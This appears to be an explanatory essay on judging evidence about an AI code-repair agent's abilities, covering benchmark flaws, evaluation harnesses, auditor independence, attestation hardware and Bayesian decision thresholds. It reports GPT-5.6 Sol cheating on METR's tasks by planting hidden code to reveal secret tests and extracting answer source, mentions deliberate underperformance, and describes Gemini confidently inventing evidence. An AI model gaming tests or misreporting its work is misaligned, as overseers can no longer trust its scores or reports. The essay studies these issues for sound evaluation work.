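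The evaluator could use a direct probe, asking the repair agent whether it handles timing faults, or an indirect probe, giving it code that contains one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has published a library of 20 probes that uses both methods to test what AI systems say about their own values, biases and limits. In one indirect probe, the system drafts a reply to a customer, and the tester notes which value comes first in the draft.

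The Cloud Security Alliance's *From Declaration to Detection* (2026) reports the first comparison, between Gemini and Claude. A human rater put each response into one of five categories: explicit, implicit, evasion, contradiction or null. In 5 of 9 comparisons, direct and indirect probes of the same attribute produced responses in different categories.

This is some evidence that a system's answer to a plain question may not match its behaviour, but it rests on only nine comparisons. If they were a random sample of attributes, the Wilson interval for the rate of divergence would run from 27% to 81%. A difference in category also isn't always a conflict, since a system that states a value explicitly when asked but shows it only implicitly in a task would count as divergent. The probes concern values and self-knowledge, so we can't use the result to estimate how often a claim about code repair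 would fail in practice.

The probes that best separated the two systems were questions about things a system can't know. When asked for evidence that people from poorer countries had helped shape its values, Gemini gave three confident paragraphs about specific initiatives, while Claude began by saying it couldn't show such evidence. An evaluator could test the repair agent in a similar way by asking for its success rate on a payment library that doesn't exist.

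The Alliance bars systems under test from rating themselves, and it stores every response with a hash so that others can check the ratings. Raters can still be wrong. The Alliance's rater marked Gemini's statement that it was "Gemini 3 Flash" as a fabrication, on the grounds that no Gemini 3 had been released. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), from two months earlier, lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models METR had already measured, so Gemini may have been right about its name. Readers can spot this possible error only because the Alliance published Gemini's answer along with the rating.

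### Ten attempts at a simulated network

In some of the more expensive tests, government institutes build whole computer networks for agents to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens.

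Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps gives more information from each costly run than a pass/fail score, which would have given Opus a zero and hidden how far it got. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, so a higher limit might have produced more complete takeovers.

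AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, because the test network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model failed to complete a second network, which includes industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

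AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which took over "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. The Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% for the older version and 31% to 83% for the newer one. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three successes would occur about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed the industrial network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Together, the two results are stronger evidence of a real improvement than the result on "The Last Ones" alone.

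By the end of the year AISI had built a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Its machines have automated protection, and it has no planted attack route for the agent to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

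These costs cover the use of the models but not the specialists who designed and checked the network. Even at $168 and 15.4 hours per run, the 300 runs without a failure needed to rule out a 1% failure rate would cost about $50,000 and take more than six months if done one after another.

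## When a test result misstates what the agent will do

Running 300 tests instead of 20 reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a fault in the test. If the evaluator's scoring program rejects a certain kind of good patch, it will keep rejecting that kind however many tests she runs. Even an accurate score may be wrong for the repair agent the retailer hires if the provider has changed the agent since she tested it.

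### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out what its moves do and how to win, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses, the software that shows a model the state of its task and carries out the actions it chooses. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

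The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model write notes and choose which to keep, but the model loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise the history when it grows too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
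|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost about $23,500, compared with $26,100. Someone who tested Astra only in the Standard harness would also conclude that reasoning effort greatly affects performance, because scores there differ by up to 45 points across effort settings, compared with about three points in the Provider Adapter.

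Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. In a third harness, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

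A score can mislead when it is quoted without its test conditions. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

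ARC Prize now publishes both results with clear labels. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly recommends that evaluators in general should explain why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to. The retailer will use the repair agent through the provider's own service, so a test through that service is a better guide than a test of the bare model in a neutral harness. But if the retailer's orchestrator passes on only the last few messages of a long job, the agent will lose track of what it has already found, and even that test will overstate how well it will do.

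### Why a failure shows less than a success

Two months before the Astra result, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of the cut-off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text.

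OpenAI ran the new test itself and had an obvious interest in finding that its model was better than the official score suggested. But ARC Prize later measured a larger gain when it gave Astra the same kinds of features, so the explanation is credible. Sol's original test used a simple, uniform harness for good reasons, but its score greatly understated what the model could do with a better memory.

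Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. If the repair agent fixes a bug it has never seen, and the evaluator has ruled out cheating, she knows it can fix at least some bugs of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have misread a vague instruction, missed a tool it needed, lost its notes halfway through or deliberately underperformed. She has to rule out the other explanations before she can conclude that the agent can't do the work.

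She can strengthen that conclusion by trying several prompts, allowing more time, asking the provider how it sets the agent up, and reading the records of failed runs. If six runs ended because the test runner wasn't installed, they are weak evidence about the agent's skill. Her report should describe these efforts, because failing after one attempt with a generic prompt is a very different result from failing after two weeks of attempts with the provider's help.

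How much this matters depends on what the retailer wants to know. If the retailer worries that the agent could read stored card numbers, a failed attempt with poor tools is weak evidence that it can't. If the retailer wants the billing job repaired tonight, a failure under its own conditions counts fully, even if the agent would have succeeded elsewhere. A single successful repair is also limited evidence for that purpose, because it shows that the agent can do the job but not how often it will.

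### Faulty tasks

Even a well-configured agent will get the wrong score if the tasks are faulty. Several of the studies described earlier used SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model the description of a real software issue and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the issue is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 problems and kept 500.

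OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rechecked 138 of the benchmark's problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

Most of the faults were tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test file imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. In one case, the original programmer fixed three issues together, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

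The 59.4% figure is a share of only the problems OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them. That share is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. An excellent agent with no advance knowledge of the solutions might therefore score no higher than about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

Some models had advance knowledge of the test problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web software the problem involved. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description. GPT-5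 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the worst cases for leaks.

The two faults push scores in opposite directions, so a score affected by both can still look reasonable. They also make it hard to interpret small differences between models, such as the five-point gap CAISI found between DeepSeek V4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on this benchmark.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the code and ran tests, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of the tasks broken. Separately, groups of five engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks and judged 249 broken. Neither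 review covered the tasks that the filter didn't flag, so more tasks may be broken.

This audit found some tests that were too strict and others so lenient that they let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents that reviewed the tasks did so in 4.1%. Lenient tests are more dangerous for a buyer than strict ones because they hide bad work.

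The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a perfect score on the rest would give only 70 points, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. A model could pass a broken task because the tests are lenient, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it already knows the solution. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

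The finding also weakens some evidence about overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues compared agents' predictions with their results on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. If 30 of those tasks were broken and each had marked a correct patch as a failure, the three models' overconfidence would shrink from between 34 and 55 points to between 4 and 25. That is an extreme assumption, and lenient tests would have made the agents look less overconfident than they were, but the published figures are probably somewhat too high.

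Our evaluator can avoid the worst of this by writing her own bugs and keeping them private. She should also check the tests themselves. Two engineers could repair each bug independently, and both repairs should pass. She could then run the tests on a patch that she knows charges customers twice, and they should reject it. OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to find faults in tests that programmers had written for their own projects, so she should plan for similar review before the first run.

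### Counting dishonest successes

An agent can also pass a sound task without doing the work. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed details of the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer.

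| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (those attempts left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. It can also be too generous, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several long tasks, which matter most for a high estimate. The figure of over 270 hours may overstate Sol's skills.

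METR's own test did not settle the question, but METR still judged that Sol's ability in software and research tasks was not far beyond that of other leading models. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on OpenAI's other benchmark scores, so it relied partly on the developer's own figures.

The range would be much narrower for the repair agent, but the evaluator's choice would still matter. Suppose the agent properly repairs 70 of 100 bugs, uses special tricks to pass the tests for another 15, and fails on the remaining 15. Its score is 70% if the evaluator counts the tricks as failures, 82% if she leaves them out (70 of 85), and 85% if she counts them as successes. The retailer needs the 70% figure, because a trick that passes the test leaves the billing fault in place.

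Anyone relying on a test result should also ask for the rate of cheating as a separate number. If an agent fails 30 times and admits each failure, an engineer has 30 known problems. If half of those failures look like successes, the engineer may not find that half until customers complain. METR adds that the rate can depend on the prompt and the exact wording of the task, so an evaluator should publish both.

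### Unreliable judges

When no program can score the work, the evaluator may use other models as judges, and their error rates can change with the material. Kadaboina tested this in a small pilot while developing Pramāṇa. He took 40 problems from HumanEval and 60 from MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, and made a faulty copy of each reference solution, for instance by swapping an operator or shifting a number by one. Groups of three models then voted on whether each solution, original or altered, contained a bug.

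| Reviewers (majority vote) | HumanEval reference solutions flagged | MBPP reference solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 5.0% | 41.7% |
| Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B | 27.5% | 60.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 three times | 27.5% | 66.7% |

The same three Claude models, with the same prompt, flagged 2 of 40 supposedly correct solutions in one collection and 25 of 60 in the other. A report that gave only the share of bugs caught would still have made every group look excellent, because each caught at least 96% of the altered solutions in both collections.

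Some of those flags were correct, because the reviewers caught real defects in MBPP's reference solutions that its tests miss. Kadaboina thinks this may explain much of the gap, but he can't say how much. Only one person decided which flags were justified. The prompt was also chosen using problems that overlapped with those in the experiment, and it may have suited one collection better. He presents the pilot as exploratory, and its artificial bugs may be easier to spot than real ones.

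Such a difference could change an agent's score even if its work stayed the same. Suppose the repair agent delivers 80 good patches and 20 bad ones. By a rough calculation, judges that behaved as the three Claude models did on HumanEval would pass 76 patches. If they behaved as they did on MBPP, and all their flags on good patches were mistakes, they would pass about 47.

Adding judges didn't reliably help. The three copies of Haiku ran at their least random setting and gave identical answers, so the second and third votes added no information. Changing the voting rule mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. When all three Claude models had to agree before flagging a solution, they caught 88% of the bugs and flagged 10% of the reference solutions. When any one of them could flag it, they caught 99% and flagged 54%.

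Before relying on judges, the evaluator should check them on good and bad patches, labeled by at least two people, from the same kind of code as her test. She should report the judges' error rates on that sample next to the agent's score.

### What the word "third-party" leaves open

The evaluator in this example works for neither the agent nor its provider, but the provider may still pay her, suggest the bugs, limit what she can see, or decide whether anyone reads her report.

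METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its own tasks and had unusually good access, including Sol's unedited reasoning, a version without its usual restrictions and a guide to setting up the agent software. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. It also discloses that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

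A right to block a report matters even if nobody uses it, because readers see only the reports that are published. Suppose the repair agent fixes 75% of bugs in the long run. It will score at least 18 out of 20 in about 9% of honest tests. If its provider pays five independent evaluators to run one test each and can publish only the best result, the chance that it will have such a score to publish rises to 38%, even if all five evaluators are honest. The retailer should ask whether it would have seen the report if the agent had done badly.

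Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose rules for audits of leading AI developers that address most of these points. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would set their own metrics and criteria instead of confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A separate body would watch the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

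The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an auditor had to take on trust:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes in risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
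- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The levels describe confidence in the findings, not the quality of the product, so an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond doubt that an agent performs badly. Brundage and colleagues also wrote them for safety and security at a few large companies. A small firm selling a repair agent is unlikely to open its records to that extent, but an evaluator could still state what she checked herself and what she accepted from the provider. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI systems and would gain from a larger market for audits.

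The Frontier Model Forum (2025), AI developers' own industry body, proposes a more modest role for outside assessments. It describes them as a complement to a company's internal ones, useful "where appropriate" for confirming claims, adding independent methods and bringing in expertise. The company therefore decides when an outsider is needed. Governments are also setting expectations through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins the national AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance to third-party evaluators, whom it calls crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

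The hardest of these problems is that an evaluator who depends on a provider's fees may lose the next contract if she reports a poor score. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Evaluators would then no longer depend on fees from the particular company they assess. But the forum's members are the companies under assessment, so someone else would have to choose the evaluators. For repair agents, a group of customers such as retailers could instead share the cost of one test, choose the bugs and agree in advance to publish the result.

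### The agent tested and the agent hired

The repair agent may have a new model, new instructions or new tools by the time the orchestrator reads the evaluator's report. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend listing the assumptions behind every finding and having the finding lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

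Software can check some of those assumptions. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that names an agent's model and version and contains a hash of its tools. The hash covers each tool's name, version, permissions and code. Before the agent may use a protected resource, the verifier computes the hash of its current tools:

access only if H(current tools) = H(certified tools)

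Suppose a provider certifies the repair agent with a code generator and a test runner, and the agent later adds a web browser from a marketplace. Zhou calls this silent capability escalation, because under existing systems the agent's credentials would stay valid. With the new certificate, the hashes would differ, and the agent would lose access until a person or organisation approved the change. Its conversation history and memories don't affect the hash, so ordinary use wouldn't require new approval.

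Even a spelling correction in a tool's code would void the certificate, just as a new browser would, but the method does not detect some other changes. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so the owner could change how the tool works without changing the hash. The certificate also has no separate field for the agent's standing instructions, although Anumati's consent records include them in their hash. A provider could tell its agent to save money by making fewer checks without changing the tools or model name.

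Outright substitution is harder to detect because, as with Anumati's hash, the verifier has only the provider's word for which model is running. Zhou suggests replaying some of the agent's past work. A verifier sends the recorded inputs to the declared model and looks for answers that differ by more than an agreed amount. If n replays all match, the possible divergence ε from the declared model has an upper limit:

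ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α set at 0.05, this is the same formula that gave the earlier limit on double charges, so bringing the limit down to 1% again takes about 300 clean results. Replays also work better for some models than others. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that the least repeatable varied 5.8 times as much as the most repeatable. If a model often gives different answers to the same question, an honest provider might fail the check, or a verifier might have to make the check so loose that a substitute would pass.

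An expiry date is a cruder safeguard that needs no information from the provider. If the evaluator's credential lasts 90 days, nobody can use it in the fourth month, whether or not the agent has changed. But an expiry date doesn't protect against a change on the second day, and someone has to pay for another test even if the agent is the same. A sensible credential would have both an expiry date and a list of changes that end it sooner.

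The new test doesn't always have to be as long as the first. Suppose the agent repaired 84% of bugs in its original test and the provider then updates its model. The evaluator could try 20 new bugs and repeat the full test if the agent repairs fewer than 14. If the agent's success rate were still 84%, she would repeat the full test unnecessarily about 3% of the time. She would detect a drop to 60% about three times out of four, but would miss a drop to 75% almost four times out of five. Running a short test after each update and a full one at longer intervals would resemble the mix of quick monitoring and deep reviews that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

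### Hardware that proves which code ran

A trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware that TessIndex uses, isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. It can provide proof about a provider's software, so that others don't have to take the provider's word for it. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use one to prove that an agent's answers have passed through a guardrail, a program that checks what an agent receives and sends.

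The proof works in four steps:

1. The hardware loads the public guardrail program and computes its hash, m, which the paper calls a measurement.
2. The guardrail runs the agent on a request, x, checks the result and returns a response, r.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains m and a second hash, d = Hash(x, r), with a key that the provider can't reach.
4. The customer computes both hashes independently, compares them with the signed ones and checks the signature.

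If the hashes match, the customer knows the published guardrail produced this response to this request. When Jin and colleagues changed one line of the guardrail, one byte of the signed statement, or the response itself, the check detected each change. Running inside the protected area made the agent 34% slower on average. The computer cost 19 cents an hour instead of about one cent, mainly because the guardrail and everything it needed had to fit in memory.

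The experiment proves nothing about the agent behind the guardrail. The developer keeps the agent's instructions secret, so the system deliberately leaves the agent out of the measurement. The language model, GPT-5.1, also ran outside the protected hardware, on its provider's servers. The customer can see in the guardrail's public code which service it calls and how, but has to trust that service to run the model it advertises. A repair agent built the same way could pass every check even if the company hosting its model swapped in a weaker one.

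To link a test to a later job, the hardware would have to measure the model and the rest of the agent during both. Jin and colleagues describe attestable audits, a system by Schnabl and colleagues (2025) that does this for models. It runs a benchmark on a model inside protected hardware, and customers can later confirm that they are talking to the model that passed. This is practical when the provider has its own copy of the model. If the provider rents the model from another company, that company has to take part.

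*TessIndex*, the registry that awards "Verified" status for a task completed in such hardware, also has randomly chosen verifiers check the run. They must first put down money, which they could lose for careless or dishonest checking. They compare the record of the run with fixed conditions called predicates. If enough of them agree, the registry stores a hash of the evidence on a blockchain, where nobody can alter it unnoticed. A search can then rank agents with verified capabilities above those that have only declared them.

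But the agent's provider selects the predicates from a library and states the agent's claimed outcome. The provider therefore has a large say in what counts as success, a choice that Brundage and colleagues would give to the auditor. A repair agent's provider could choose "the patch compiles" over "no customer pays twice". Random selection and deposits would help ensure that verifiers checked the first condition honestly, but the retailer would still not know whether the second was true. The paper presents a design and reports no results on whether verified agents do better work.

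TessIndex would also require a proof for each finished job and hold the customer's payment until verifiers accept the proof. This would catch some changes that a one-time check would miss, as long as the predicates describe what the customer needs.

Zhou argues that trusted hardware can't replace the certificate, because an agent could run in a protected area and still acquire new tools. Even a measurement of the whole agent wouldn't cover its surroundings. The repair agent might depend on an outside search service that has got worse since the test, or the retailer might give it a kind of bug the evaluator never tested.

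Hardware proof also can't improve the code it identifies. Jin and colleagues note that guardrails make mistakes and that a malicious developer can learn to get around them, so they warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. The same applies to capability. If the evaluator found that version 2.3 fixes single-function bugs but fails on timing faults, a valid hardware proof confirms only that the orchestrator has hired version 2.3, which still has trouble with timing faults.

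## How far each kind of evidence should move a decision

To decide whether to let the patch go live, an orchestrator needs two probabilities. The first is the chance that the patch will work, which Bayes' rule gives from the card, the test result and the hardware proof that the orchestrator has hired version 2.3. The second is the minimum chance of success that the retailer should accept, which depends on what the retailer would gain or lose.

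### What a claim and a test are each worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every code-repair agent is either competent or weak. Competent agents fix 95% of single-function bugs and weak ones fix 60%. Competent agents make up 30% of those the orchestrator can find. Providers claim this bug-fixing skill for 99% of the competent agents and 90% of the weak ones.

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 30% chance of competence means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The rule is

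new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the agent is competent, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agent is weak. For the provider's claim, it is 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by 1.1 gives 0.47, which raises the chance that the agent is competent from 30% to 32%.

The agent's own "90%" for the billing bug probably has a ratio near 1 too. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, so a weak agent may well give a high estimate.

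Now suppose an evaluator tests the agent on 20 bugs and passes it if it repairs at least 19. The chances of a pass are

competent agent: 0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.736

weak agent: 0.6²⁰ + 20 × 0.4 × 0.6¹⁹ ≈ 0.00052

The likelihood ratio is about 1,400, which raises the chance of competence from 30% to 99.8%. After a result like that, the orchestrator can ignore the agent's own claim, because including it would barely change the estimate.

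The evaluator should report the exact score as well as whether the agent passed. An agent that repaired 18 bugs would fail this test, but a score of 18 is 61 times as likely from a competent agent as from a weak one. An orchestrator that saw only "failed" would put the chance that the agent is competent at 10%, when the score would justify 96%.

### The bar for using the agent

A competent agent can still fail tonight, so the orchestrator has to convert the chance of competence, q, into a chance that the patch will work:

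p = 0.95 × q + 0.60 × (1 − q)

This gives 70.5% with no evidence, 71.2% after the claim and 94.9% after the test.

Let G be what the retailer gains from a successful repair, compared with leaving the job to its own engineer, and L what it loses if the patch fails. Using the agent is worth p × G − (1 − p) × L on average, which is positive when

p > L / (L + G)

If the gain from a good patch equals the loss from a failed one, the orchestrator should use the agent when its chance of success is above 50%. The agent meets that bar even without its claim. If the loss is nine times the gain, perhaps because a failed patch charges customers twice, the bar is 90%. The orchestrator should then not use the agent based on its claim alone, but should use it given the clean test result.

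Doctors have had a version of this rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting examples. A doctor may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but wants near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

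The retailer can also accept weaker evidence if it makes failure less costly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task that should affect how an agent delegates it, including how serious a failure would be, whether its effects can be undone, and how easily the result can be checked. Suppose the retailer tries each patch on a copy of the billing system, and this catches four out of five bad patches at negligible cost without rejecting good ones. If the retailer has only the agent's claim, the chance of a bad patch going live falls from 29% to about 6%. Using the agent is now worthwhile even when failure costs nine times the gain, although the orchestrator has learned nothing new about the agent.

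### The ceiling on a test result

The ratio of 1,400 assumes that the test works perfectly. But a pass may say nothing about the agent doing the job if the answers had leaked, the scoring was too lenient or the provider has since swapped the model. Let e be the chance that a pass would have appeared whatever that agent's quality. The likelihood ratio becomes

[e + (1 − e) × 0.736] / [e + (1 − e) × 0.00052]

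| Chance e of a meaningless pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the agent is competent | Chance that the patch works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| 1% | 70 | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| 5% | 15 | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| 10% | 7.6 | 76.5% | 86.8% |

With a bar of 90%, the answer is barely yes at 5% and returns to no at 10%. The change comes at about 5.3%.

When e is 5%, 14% of the agents that pass are weak, so passing a "95% reliable" test doesn't make an agent 95% likely to be competent. Most agents were weak to begin with, so a fair number of them pass even when the chance of a meaningless pass is small.

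The ratio cannot exceed about 1/e, because a weak agent always has at least a probability e of passing. If e is 10%, even a test with thousands of bugs could give a ratio of at most 10, and the chance that the patch works would be at most 88.4%. The retailer needs a ratio of 14 to reach 90%, and no test can give that if e is above about 7%. DNA evidence has the same limit. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons, a reported match has a ratio of at most about 10,000, even if only one person in a billion shares the profile.

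*Probing the Improbable* (2008) similarly argues that a scientific estimate of a rare disaster gives its probability assuming the reasoning behind the estimate is correct. The paper recommends having other people repeat the calculation independently, and also using other theories and models to predict the risk.

A second evaluator could do this for the repair agent. Suppose she writes her own bugs and scoring program, and her test also has an e of 10%, independent of the first. Two passes then have a combined ratio of about 58 and raise the chance of success to 93.6%. But if she borrows the first evaluator's scoring program and that program accepts anything, the second pass adds no evidence. Changing the model after both tests would undermine both results.

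### When a test is worth its price

Before paying for a test, the retailer should ask whether any result would change what it does. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* likewise says that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient. When gain and loss are equal, the retailer shouldn't pay anything to find out whether the repair agent is competent. Even a weak agent succeeds 60% of the time, above the 50% needed to justify using it, so the retailer would use the agent whatever the test showed.

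When failure is expensive, the value of the test can be worked out in dollars. Suppose a good repair is worth $1,000 and a failed one costs $9,000. Using a competent agent then earns an average of $500 per job, and using a weak one loses $3,000. Without a test, the retailer declines the agent and gets nothing. With a test, it uses the agent only after a pass, so the test is worth

$500 × (chance that the agent is competent and passes) − $3,000 × (chance that it is weak and passes)

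For the 20-bug test this is $500 × 0.2208 − $3,000 × 0.00037, or about $109.

| What the retailer finds out | Value for one job |
|---|---|
| For certain whether the agent is competent | $150 |
| Whether it repairs at least 19 of 20 bugs, in a sound test | $109 |
| Whether it repairs 6 of 6 bugs, in a sound test | $12 |
| Whether it repairs at least 19 of 20, with an e of 5% | $6 |
| Whether it repairs at least 19 of 20, with an e of 10% | $0 |

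A competent agent has about a 74% chance of passing the 6-bug test and about the same chance of passing the 20-bug test. The 20-bug test is worth nine times as much because only about 1 in 1,900 weak agents pass it, compared with 1 in 21 for the 6-bug test. A five-bug test would be worth nothing because the retailer would decline the agent whatever the result. Even five successes out of five would bring the chance that the patch works to only 88.4%.

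The fifth row is also zero because a pass wouldn't change the decision. If the retailer has $100 to spend, it may do better to pay someone to check the scoring program than to buy more bugs.

No test of the agent's competence could be worth more than $150 for a single job. But if the retailer expects 50 similar jobs and the agent stays the same, the 20-bug test is worth about $5,500. It would be worth even more to a group of retailers that shared the result.

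The value of a test also depends on how common competent agents are. According to *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, Pauker and Kassirer added two thresholds to their model in 1980. Below the test threshold, the disease is too unlikely for a doctor to test or treat. Above the treatment threshold, the doctor can treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that both can be derived from the model's original threshold and the accuracy of the test.

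If the 20-bug test cost $50, the retailer should turn down untested agents when fewer than about 14% of them are competent. It should use them without a test when more than about 94% are competent, and pay for the test when the share is in between. A more expensive test would narrow that middle range from both ends.

### Reports that share a source

The orchestrator may find the skill "fix code" on the repair agent's card, in the agent's own reply and in various online directories. If it treated each mention as new evidence, it would multiply the odds of success by 1.1 every time. After 28 mentions, the odds would be about 14 times higher, and the estimated chance of success would pass 90%. A provider could generate that many mentions in an afternoon by submitting its card to directories.

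Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if each one takes account of what the orchestrator already knows. The ratio for a second report is

P(second report, given the first, if competent) / P(second report, given the first, if weak)

A directory that copies every card will repeat the claim whether or not the agent is competent. The probability of repetition is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio for the repetition is also 1. Twenty-eight copies of the claim therefore have a combined ratio of 1.1, the same as the claim made once.

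Reports that aren't exact copies can still overlap. Two evaluators may test the agent on different bugs from the same public collection, which was in the training data of the agent's model. The agent's reply may be worded differently from its card but come from a model whose instructions include the card. The second report may then still add some evidence, but less than it would alone, and the orchestrator needs to know how each attester reached its conclusion.

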